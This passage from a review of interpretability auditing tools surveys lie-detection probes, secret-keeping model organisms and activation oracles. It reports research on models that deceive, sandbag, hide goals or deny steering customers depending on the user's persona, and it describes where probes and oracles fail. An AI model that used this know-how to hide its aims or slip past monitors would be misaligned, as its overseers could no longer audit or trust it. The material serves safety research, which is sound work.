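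*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used the same test sets with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on the role-playing examples had an AUROC of 0.87 on one version of the insider trading test, 0.71 on another and 0.61 on sandbagging.

To find the cause, Yoo and Skapars used principal component analysis to reduce the role-playing activations to the 100 directions along which they varied most. Probes trained on the test sets themselves, using only those directions, scored between 0.87 and 0.95. Those directions therefore contained the needed information, but the role-playing examples had led the original probe to rely on the wrong ones. A search that checked its results against labelled test examples found sets of eight to 15 directions, on average, that carried over well. To choose directions without those labels,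 Yoo and Skapars had a language model read examples from each direction and judge which directions looked general. This raised the weaker insider trading score from 0.71 to 0.88, but the sandbagging score only from 0.61 to 0.66.

### Which kinds of lie probes miss

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, Liars' Bench, that varies both why a model lies and what it lies about. Existing detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings. Moustafa and colleagues tested several probes on four of these settings, using the model Mistral Small 3.1. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset in which an assistant fabricates, omits or exaggerates. The table gives AUROCs for an ordinary linear probe at two depths in the model. The last column is for a probe that they trained on half of a setting's examples and tested on the other half. This probe reads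 the activations after a follow-up question about deception.

| What the model lies about | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself, such as whether it is an AI, because it has instructions to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, after training to keep this secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
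| The answer to a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probe did best where the model had instructions to deceive, which is the setting most like the training data of many probes. It was close to useless on the gender secret. On hazardous knowledge, it scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies about 86% of the time. Kretschmar and colleagues had found the same reversal in Llama 3.3 70B. Flipping the scores would give a good detector, but an auditor would need labels to know that they were reversed.

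The last column suggests that the failures are not due to missing information, although a probe trained within one setting can exploit any difference between its honest and dishonest examples. Training on more varied lies didn't solve the problem either, since the full mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of the four settings. The study was small and had no significance tests, so the ordering of the training sets may not hold up, but the reversal is too large to be noise.

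Some of the labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety training recheck the Llama answers to the hazardous multiple-choice questions. Its judgments differed from 13% of the labels on honest answers and 34% of the labels on lies. If those labels are wrong, even a perfect lie detector would score poorly.

### Do sparse autoencoders help?

If ordinary probes pick up the wrong features, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might help by separating the features before the probe is trained. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an answer to a science question was correct. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of standard probes and then from the same set plus SAE probes. With plenty of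 data, they picked an SAE probe for only 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them did not help on average when data were scarce or unbalanced either. In a direct comparison on data with some wrong labels, SAE probes did no better than an ordinary linear probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes and ordinary linear probes on eight datasets that differed from the training data, for example by switching language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse, but a person could read which features they relied on. A probe for the phrase "living room" used a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved its AUROC on the changed data by 0.024.

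The results for lies are similar. Moustafa and colleagues compared ordinary and SAE probes on Gemma 2 27B in the four settings above. Both types of probe had AUROCs of 0.67 on instructed deception and 0.48 on hazardous questions. On the gender secret, the AUROC was 0.51 for ordinary probes and 0.46 for SAE probes, and on hazardous knowledge it was 0.35 for ordinary probes and 0.31 for SAE probes.

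### The problem of labelling deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to evaluating these detectors is a lack of trustworthy test cases. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label a transcript as deceptive in this sense, a researcher has to determine what the model believed and what it was trying to do, and the transcript seldom shows either.

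Smith and colleagues first warn that behaviour can mislead people without any strategy behind it. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play. It may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the learned habit looks like the better and simpler explanation. Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been planning to get past a monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. They suspect a habit, but say that further experiments are needed to settle the question.

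Another difficulty is that a model may be role-playing rather than deliberately deceiving anyone. In one example from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also wrote stage directions about its ramrod posture, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. The insider trading test has the same ambiguity, because the model is told to play a trading bot.

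A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, one message telling it to stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it drop a MASK character. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its false statements about itself were honest.

These examples show that one transcript can fit two accounts of what the model was doing, though none of them proves that a model was not deceiving anyone. An AUROC computed under one account may mean little under the other. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether probes detect strategic deception, and they do not claim that probes will fail.

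### Taking labels from a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can use a statement such as "I should deny this" to label the answer that follows as a lie. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But this method labels a deceptive answer as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its intent, so it cannot show whether a detector works on a model that doesn't write down its plans.

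Cooney and colleagues combined it with another workaround, training a known belief into a model. They made 13 model organisms that reason openly about a secret and then deny it. One "knows" that the user is a woman. It uses feminine grammar when it translates her sentences into French, but says it has no information about her gender. Smith and colleagues had objected that training may produce a reflex instead of a belief. The translations partly answer this objection because they are a different task from the denials.

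Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models that had been prompted to lie and on models that had been trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method scored 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on trained ones. A new probe, which reads the activation as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

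The older method's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The method still usually ranked lies above honest answers, but a threshold chosen on ordinary chat no longer separated them. An auditor with one model and no labelled lies has to rely on such a threshold.

### What the probes were tracking

Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its ordinary role as an assistant. Most of the probes had AUROCs of about 0.9, but every lie followed a prompt describing a strange character and every honest answer followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt.

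They therefore placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt. The instructed-dishonesty probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the "did you lie?" probe from 0.90 to 0.33. A probe trained on DolusChat stayed at 0.90. The honest and dishonest replies in DolusChat follow the same prompt, so recognizing the prompt could not help the probe separate them during training.

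In another test, the model had to do simple sums, such as adding 7 and 6, and give the answer in square brackets. Correct answers appeared in round brackets, which broke the instruction, and wrong answers appeared in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, some as low as 0.03. The exception was a probe that gave reversed results on other tests. The probes had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. This makes sense because models are normally instructed to be honest, so a lie usually breaks their instructions.

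Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on factual statements and on questions the model was told to answer wrongly. It scored 0.98 on the characters, even when both kinds of answer had the same prompt, and 1.00 on the sums. The perfect score is unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove that shortcut. The result on the characters is better evidence, but it may not hold up. On the newer model Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for shortcuts and still scored only 0.17 on the characters, so there are probably other shortcuts that nobody has identified.

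A probe may also separate lies from honest statements by the length of the prompt. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that worked across model families and languages. The prompts for lies averaged 73 tokens and the honest ones 43, so the researchers padded the honest prompts with filler to show that the probe was not measuring length.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests why some probes generalise widely and others fail badly. Models may have some directions that track truth across many subjects and others that track it only within one. Both kinds of result would then be correct, but a broadly trained probe could still miss a new kind of deception.

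### Wider training data

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most positive results so far. It looks for statements that the model believes to be false, rather than trying to label deceptive intent. Smith and colleagues had considered this approach and noted that it still requires a claim about belief. *Telling FIBS* avoids this problem in training by using lies that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so the label does not depend on the model.

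They collected 163,016 such transcripts from 28 sources. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. "Yes" is a lie after a false answer and honest after a true one, so a probe cannot identify lies from the word alone. They trained linear probes and more complex ones that combine many layers and tokens.

The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents instructed to secretly carry out a harmful side task. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "yes" and "no". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, against 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out. But the agents were following instructions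 to misbehave, so the test does not show how well the probes would work on an agent with aims of its own.

Their tests on hidden goals are closer to an audit. They used eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and asked each about goals that it had and goals that it did not have. Each model denied having any of them, so an outside reader could not tell the lies from the honest denials. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the models, just over 0.8 on the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at maths. These results are much better than Cooney and colleagues' results, but the researchers again kept only lies that were evident from the model's written reasoning. The probes also did no better than a method that ignores activations and compares how likely the model is to admit having lied with how likely it is to deny it. Both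 had a median AUROC of 0.91.

Hollinsworth and colleagues investigated the maths model and concluded that the probe was probably right, since the model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They may be correct, but part of their evidence came from activation oracles, which themselves need validation. Researchers who revise a label after it conflicts with a probe's output risk the incorporation bias that affects medical studies.

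They also tested the probes on models developed in China, which sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions without being set up to do so for the experiment. The probes separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This partly answers the complaint that researchers study only artificial lies. But another company's language model had labeled the answers by reading them, so the text alone was enough to tell them apart, and a probe could have picked up the same differences.

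The most worrying result for auditors comes from the eighth model organism, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. When the prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt described a free user, the model behaved normally and gave the same denials, and the probe flagged 2% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate persona for free users, which in some sense believes that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe's results were correct, but an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have found almost nothing.

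## How well do activation oracles recover secrets that a model was trained to keep?

An auditor can ask an activation oracle any question in plain language, whereas a probe can only test for what its training labels define. This matters because an auditor looking for a secret may not know beforehand what to test for. The best-known tests of activation oracles use models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). These models were trained to act on a piece of information while refusing to reveal it.

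### Three kinds of secret

Each Taboo model gives hints about a secret word. Cywiński and colleagues made three from Gemma 2 9B, with the secret words "gold", "moon" and "cloud". They trained each on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses, and on 150 in which the user demands the word and the assistant refuses. The secret word never appears in this data, so the "gold" model had to infer its word from hints, such as that the substance doesn't tarnish and that Olympic athletes chase it.

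The gender models, also made from Gemma 2 9B, come in two versions. The first treats every user as a woman, and the second treats every user as a man. Their training data includes 500 questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. When a user asks how much iron they need, the first version recommends 18 milligrams a day and the second recommends 8. If the user asks which gender the model is assuming, it replies that it cannot tell.

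The hidden-instruction model is made from the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt contains an ordinary question, such as when smartphones were first made, and an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into seemingly random characters. If the decoded instruction is "deliver your message as a telegram", the model answers in that style but refuses to decode the instruction for the user.

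Unlike the word and the gender, the instruction is in the prompt, written in Base64, which anyone who recognises it can decode in seconds. To keep the test from being trivial, Cywiński and colleagues used a small model that cannot read Base64 as the auditor.

### What the older tools found

In each trial, a small language model acts as the auditor. It reads one exchange with the secret-keeping model, along with the output of one tool, and guesses the secret. It is told what kind of secret to look for. It gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 rates how close each guessed instruction is to the true one, and only the best rating counts.

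Cywiński and colleagues used two sets of prompts. Standard prompts are ordinary requests, such as "Hint me" for the Taboo models. In direct prompts, the user demands the secret, for example by posing as a developer who needs the word for a bug report.

The white-box tools included the logit lens, SAEs and a method similar to the logit lens that lists the words whose internal representations most resemble the activation. The most successful black-box methods were two forms of prefilling. In one, the auditor starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:". In the other, the model writes the user's next message, in which the user guesses the secret. This second form could work because the training taught the model to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, but may not have done so when it writes as the user.

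The table gives the auditor's scores in percent. Cywiński and colleagues tried the black-box methods only on direct prompts.

| What the auditor receives | Taboo, standard | Taboo, direct | Instruction, standard | Instruction, direct | Gender, standard | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 42 | 1 | 24 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| Exchange and logit lens | 84 | 4 | 19 | 21 | 68 | 66 |
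| Exchange and most similar words | 85 | 3 | 49 | 52 | 56 | 58 |
| Exchange and SAE descriptions | 62 | 1 | 20 | 26 | 85 | 87 |
| Exchange and prefilled reply | – | 4 | – | 96 | – | 95 |
| Exchange and model writing as the user | – | 7 | – | 97 | – | 98 |

On standard Taboo prompts, the auditor guessed the secret word 42% of the time from the hints alone and 84% of the time with the logit lens. When Cywiński and colleagues applied the logit lens to the original Gemma, which has no secret, the auditor's score fell to 19%, so the useful words came from the secret training rather than the prompt.

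The logit lens scored only 4% on direct Taboo prompts. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. It needs some internal representation of gold to give a hint about gold, but not to write "I can't reveal my secret word". The activations therefore contain the word in only a fraction of the refusals. This is a spectrum effect like those in medicine, since the mix of prompts changed while the tool, models and secrets stayed the same.

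This explanation fits Taboo better than the other secrets, for which white-box scores were about as high on direct prompts as on standard ones. The difference may come from which tokens the tools read. For Taboo, they read the markers that open the assistant's turn, when the model is about to refuse. For gender, they read words such as "I" and "my" in the user's message, where a model that treats every user as a woman may represent the user's gender regardless of the question. For the instruction, they read the encoded string itself.

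No white-box tool was best in every case. SAE descriptions were by far the best for recovering gender but didn't help recover the instruction on standard prompts. An auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect would have no way to choose which tool to use.

The black-box methods also needed tuning. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings for the gender models' replies, and accuracy on their validation data ranged from 45% to 88%. The same approach failed on Taboo, they think because training had strongly suppressed the secret English word. It worked better when they asked for the word in another language. They write in their abstract that white-box tools did best on Taboo. But they compared the two kinds of method only on direct prompts, where having the model write as the user, a black-box method, did slightly better.

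How researchers train these models may also affect the results. Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material. Karvonen and colleagues note that this reduces the concern that narrow training leaves easily readable traces in a model's activations. Tests on models trained without the chat data might therefore overestimate how well the tools work. It is unclear what proportion of chat would make the secret most like one that a model learned in ordinary training.

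### How an activation oracle works

In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about activations, an approach they called LatentQA. Karvonen and colleagues extended it with more varied training and tested the result on the secret-keeping models.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model from before it was trained to keep a secret. Its prompt contains the activations' layer number, an ordinary question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question. For three activations from layer 18, the prompt contains "Layer 18", three question marks, and then a question such as "What is the secret word?"

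The oracle processes this prompt like any other text until the end of its second layer. At that point, each placeholder has an activation of its own, hᵢ. The software adds the matching activation from the target model, vᵢ, after changing its length:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing vᵢ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖hᵢ‖ makes it as long as hᵢ, the oracle's own activation. For example, if vᵢ has a length of 200 and hᵢ a length of 50, the software shrinks vᵢ to a quarter of its length before adding it. The oracle's remaining layers then process the altered activations, and the oracle writes an answer.

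This rescaling lets the same oracle read activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjustment, but it discards any information in the activation's length. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at the second layer, the oracle's activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to addition.

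### What the oracle learns from

An untrained copy of a model is poor at answering questions about added activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks.

In the largest task, with 600,000 examples, the oracle receives one or more activations from a web page or a chat and predicts the words just before or just after them. This task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

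Another 336,000 examples are yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, which cover sentiment, true and false statements, verb tense, the gender of a person in a text, whether one sentence follows from another, named entities, and relations such as which country a city is in. In two-thirds of these examples, the oracle receives only one activation, because with the whole sequence it could often solve the task by text inversion.

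The remaining 64,000 examples are questions about system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. The target model might have instructions to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe the target model's tone or personality from its activations. In some examples, the activations come only from the conversation, not the instructions. This is the training task most like an audit, since the oracle has to work out what is influencing a model's behaviour.

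Training the oracle for the small model Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on one H100 chip. None of the training activations came from a model with a planted secret, so the secret-keeping tests measure whether what the oracle learned on the simpler training tasks carries over.

### The scores side by side

Karvonen and colleagues used the direct prompts for all three secrets. They gave the oracle the activations from every token of the prompt and asked it a single question. They took the scores for other methods from Cywiński and colleagues.

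The original results for the seven held-out classification datasets appear as charts. *Reading Between the Layers*, a report on a solo research project, describes a rerun of these tests whose results imply an average accuracy of about 70% for the released Qwen3-8B oracle and 65% for a smaller oracle.

| Test | Score without the tool | Activation oracle | Best earlier white-box method | Best black-box method |
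|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out yes-or-no classification (Qwen3-8B) | 50% | about 70% | – | – |
| User's gender | 50% | 97% | 87% | 98% |
| Hidden instruction | 13% | 59% | 52% | 97% |
| Taboo word | 1% | 21% | 4% | 7% |
| Fictional biographies, open models | about 5% | about 14% | – | – |
| Fictional biographies, Claude Haiku 3.5 | – | 35% | – | – |

For classification, "score without the tool" means the score from guessing. For the secrets, it means the auditor's score from the exchange alone. For the biographies, it means an untrained oracle's score.

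The percentages are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in how often a guess would be right. One way to adjust for this is to ask how far a score gets from guessing to perfection:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this measure, 70% on classification is 0.40, 97% on gender is 0.94, and 21% on Taboo is about 0.21. Another measure divides the score by the score expected from chance. If an auditor had to guess among 1,000 common nouns, 21% would be 210 times chance, while 70% on a yes-or-no question is only 1.4 times chance. Taboo is therefore the oracle's weakest result of the three by the first measure and its strongest by the second. The hidden-instruction score differs from these three because it is a similarity rating, not a share of correct answers.

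Even after an adjustment, the oracle did much better at finding a hidden gender than at classifying ordinary text, which included questions like whether a sentence is in English. The two results come from different models, since the gender test used Gemma and the 70% on classification is for Qwen. Still, a task that is easy for a person may not be easy for an oracle, so a classification score can't simply be treated as an upper limit on how well the tool will do in an audit.

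The similarity between training and test may matter more. The oracle did best on the gender secret, and its training data includes 48,000 examples of identifying a person's gender from a text. Those examples can't be the whole explanation, because an oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions reached 91% in its best training run. However, its second-best run, which differed only in the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training), reached 65%.

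### How to read the Taboo result

The oracle's fivefold advantage on Taboo applies to prompts that the model mostly refuses to answer. On requests for hints, a small auditor using the logit lens had already reached 84%, although the hints themselves accounted for half of that. The comparison of 21% with 4% therefore shows that the oracle recovers more from activations in which the secret is faint or often absent, not that it is five times better in general. Later researchers have also tested oracles on requests for hints. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes reading a single activation at the start of the assistant's turn, on the grounds that the model selects its hint there.

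The direct prompts do have an advantage as a test, because a refusal contains no clues to the secret word. The oracle therefore cannot infer the word from the model's hints, whereas an auditor reading a standard exchange can.

The comparison is also uneven, because Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 Taboo models while the earlier scores come from three, and some words are probably easier to find than others. An average of 21% could mean that the oracle finds each word about a fifth of the time, or that it always finds four of the 20 and never finds the rest. In the first case, an auditor could find the words by asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer, but repetition would not help in the second.

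Scoring only exact matches also hides near misses. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests Taboo models with finer measures, including how highly the oracle ranks the correct word even when it answers with another. The results confirm that a model can avoid saying a word while its activations still reveal it.

Giving the oracle only the activation from the start of the assistant's turn, instead of activations from the whole prompt, noticeably improved its Taboo score. For the oracle trained only on system-prompt questions, the score rose from 4.4% to 21.6%, about the same gain as all the additional training data had produced. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor without known answers might not be able to choose the activations this way. They recommend using the whole prompt by default, although it did worse on Taboo.

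### The hidden instruction and the fictional biographies

The oracle scores 59 on the hidden instruction, only slightly above the 52 of the best earlier white-box method and well below the 97 of prefilling. Replying to a reader who found this disappointing, Karvonen and colleagues plausibly attributed it to the target model having only partly learned to follow encoded instructions. The model scored about 50% on new encoded instructions, against 15% for the original model. If it often fails to decode the instruction while processing the prompt, no tool can find the decoded version in its activations. The model can still decode the string when prompted to write out the instruction, which would help explain prefilling's higher score.

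The low score would then be partly due to the target model. But the instruction is also the weakest test of hidden knowledge, because the prompt contains the answer in coded form. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that could not decode Base64, whereas the oracle is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which can decode some of it. An oracle that recovered the string from the activations could in principle decode it without using any hidden knowledge from the target model.

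The fictional biographies avoid this problem because the prompt contains only "My name is" and an invented person's name. Karvonen and colleagues shuffled the biographical facts among the people, so an Egyptian-sounding name doesn't help the oracle guess a person's country or favourite food. The oracle has to get the answer from the activations that the name produces in the target model.

Activation oracles gave the right answer about 14% of the time on open models and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear how high these scores could go. On a similar dataset, probes that other researchers trained for the same kind of fact reached only 25%. The Claude oracle also had a different training set-up, so its higher score does not show that larger or better models are easier to read.

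On yes-or-no versions of the questions, the oracles for Qwen and Llama did better than the target models, whose answers were close to chance. If the result holds up, the target models' activations contained information that the models could not use to answer questions in that format.

### An open-ended audit

The fourth auditing test is closer to real use because the question does not name the secret. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage dangerous sports. Half the training data was ordinary chat. They gave each model and its original version the same harmless request for a joke. They then gave the oracle the difference between the two versions' activations for the first ten tokens and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An AI agent read ten of the oracle's answers, talked to both versions of the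 model and guessed what the training had been.

The agent scored about 2 out of 5, which matched the best earlier white-box method and was slightly better than talking to the models without a tool. This was near the highest achievable score, because higher marks required the agent to notice that something was wrong with the model, and only one of the six models misbehaved significantly outside its subject. The result is impressive generalisation, since the oracle had not been trained on differences between activations.

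But a score of 2 requires naming only the rough subject of the training, such as medicine. An auditor could presumably get the same answer for a model trained on good medical advice, and would need other evidence to tell whether the model was dangerous.

### The effect of more varied training

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on both classification and auditing, rather than assuming that success at the first would carry over to the second. To see which training data helped, they compared an untrained oracle with three trained ones: one trained on system-prompt questions, one trained on those and the classification tasks, and one trained on all three tasks. The oracle trained on all three did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

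Adding tasks also adds examples, so a further comparison on Qwen3-8B held the number of examples at 400,000. An oracle trained on all three tasks beat one trained without text prediction on most tests. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still, so variety and quantity both seem to help. The exception was the biographies test on Claude, where every training mixture did about equally well.

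Training on the easy tasks improved performance on the hard ones, which supports a limited link between easy tasks and auditing. But the results don't show that an oracle's score on easy tasks predicts how well it will audit, and several details in the paper suggest that the score may not be a good predictor.

Classification accuracy was about the same whether the activations came from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the target model. But on all three secrets, the oracle did worse at three-quarters than at half, so a researcher choosing between those layers by classification accuracy would have had no reason to avoid the later one.

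Karvonen and colleagues also trained oracles to interpret SAE features, which modestly improved scores on some held-out classification tasks but brought little improvement on the auditing tests and sometimes a small decline. On Claude, changing the learning rate sometimes raised scores on yes-or-no questions while lowering them on open-ended ones, or the reverse. In each case, a developer who relied on classification scores to improve an oracle could have made it no better at auditing, or worse. These were side experiments, and nobody has yet measured how closely classification and auditing scores are related across many oracles.

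### Limits that the researchers named

Karvonen and colleagues write that their oracles often give wrong answers and do not indicate when they are unsure. The training doesn't teach an oracle to say that it doesn't know. For an auditor, this lack of warning is a greater problem than the error rate, because about four in five answers on Taboo are wrong and look no different from the correct ones. As in AuditBench, every model in the secret-keeping tests has a secret, so the scores don't measure false alarms.

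They also call their benchmarks simplified and narrow. Each target model differs from its original in one or a few ways, whereas a company's full training process changes a model in many ways. They add that simpler methods may be better for many practical problems. In an informal trial, they had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her* and found three errors among 14 details. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of which were errors, but asking Qwen follow-up questions worked about as well.

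Anthropic's summary of the research also raises the concern that an oracle may be too capable. Suppose a model has noticed several clues that a user is Irish but has not drawn that conclusion. An oracle could combine the clues and report that the model believes the user is Irish. If the user is Irish, a test that scores the oracle against facts about the user would count this answer as correct, even though it misstates what the model believes.

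Later researchers have had mixed results with the released oracles. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to check, and that the oracles confidently made things up when asked for details. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes new versions that are much more convenient but only slightly more capable.

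## How can a tool give the right answer without reading the model's hidden state?

An activation oracle that answers correctly may not have got the answer from the target model. Suppose a researcher runs a model on a sentence about the United States, gives the activations to an oracle, and asks which currency the country uses. The oracle might read "dollar" from the activations. But it would get the same score if it recovered the words "United States" (text inversion) and supplied the currency from its own knowledge, or if it guessed "dollar" without using the activations at all.

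A probe has no world knowledge, but it can pick up statistical patterns unrelated to what a model has learned. Some probes score above chance even on a network with random weights.

### Probes on untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found points in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan has so many points that some will fit any pattern by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

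Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has similar problems in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and ran it on film reviews. A probe trained on the activations still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. Random weights contain no information about films, but the network still turns different words into different activations. The probe can presumably learn from its labels that the activations for words like "terrible" go with negative reviews.

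Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained network with many random ones. The chance of seeing such a good result from a random network is estimated by this formula:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

The test used 20 random networks, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, and a layer of the trained BERT had to beat all 20 to pass the usual 5% threshold. On sentiment, every layer easily beat guessing, but none passed this test. Training may still have made a difference, because one lucky random network was enough to make a layer fail, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. But a probe can apparently do well on sentiment, a typical easy task for testing these tools, without the network having learned much about sentiment.

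Other results were better on the trained model than on random networks. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random networks, though this margin was much smaller than their margin over guessing. In a small model called Pythia, the last layers predicted the coordinates of places better than versions with random weights did. Méloux and colleagues also cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders can produce seemingly interpretable features from untrained models. They call ruling out such errors "a very low bar", since a tool can pass the test and still mislead its user about a trained model.

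### Benchmarks that need only the input text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two forerunners of activation oracles. One, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation into a copy of the model without extra training. The other uses a copy with extra training, as in Pan and colleagues' LatentQA. Researchers had already tested both on facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation.

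For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the same model the input text and the question, but no activations. Llama 3.1 8B got 64% of answers right from the text alone, while the trained reader also got 64% and Patchscopes got 38%. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%. A tool that extracted additional information from the activations should have beaten the model that saw only the text.

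They then tested whether text inversion could produce these scores. They trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at one layer, and had another model answer the questions from the reconstructions alone. That model also averaged 64% over the six categories of fact. Text inversion would therefore have been enough to produce the scores, though this doesn't prove that the trained reader worked that way.

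To remove that route, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of fictional people, so that the facts were in the target's weights and not in the input. In the first of three versions, the facts fitted the names, so a person's country could be guessed from their name. The trained reader got the country right 72% of the time, though it had never seen the biographies. In the second version, the facts were shuffled among the people, and the reader's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. It tended to give the answers that would have been right before the shuffling, which suggests that it was recovering the names and guessing from them. In the third version, both the people and the facts were invented, and neither tool got any answers right, although the target model had learned the facts.

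The zero may understate what the reader detected, because the correct answers were invented words it had never seen. It could have detected something about a person's favourite food without being able to name it. The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, which had more varied training, did recover some shuffled facts with ordinary answers. These tools can therefore read facts from a model's activations, but they usually fail.

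### When the reader knows more than the target

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they trained the reader on the invented facts and gave it activations from a Llama model that had not been trained on them. If the reader had reported only what the activations contained, it would have got nothing right, but its accuracy was between 12% and 45%, depending on the type of fact. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each type had at most ten possible answers, but the reader could guess from that list only because it had learned the list in training.

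Averaged over the six types of fact, the reader scored 27% when only the reader had learned the facts and 24% when the target had learned them too. The two tests may not have used the same people, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the target's knowledge made no obvious difference. An auditor who used such a reader could wrongly conclude that a model had learned something.

A tool's training can also stop it from reporting information that is present in a model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles trained on activations from Taboo models, each of which has a secret word. In the variant where the effect was clearest, these oracles named the secret word of the model they were trained on only 35% of the time. Oracles trained on a different Taboo model named it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret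 word, named it 94% of the time.

A probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information was still present, and the oracle had apparently learned not to output it. An auditor therefore can't conclude that the activations contain no information just because an oracle reports none.

### Tests of oracles on ordinary behaviour

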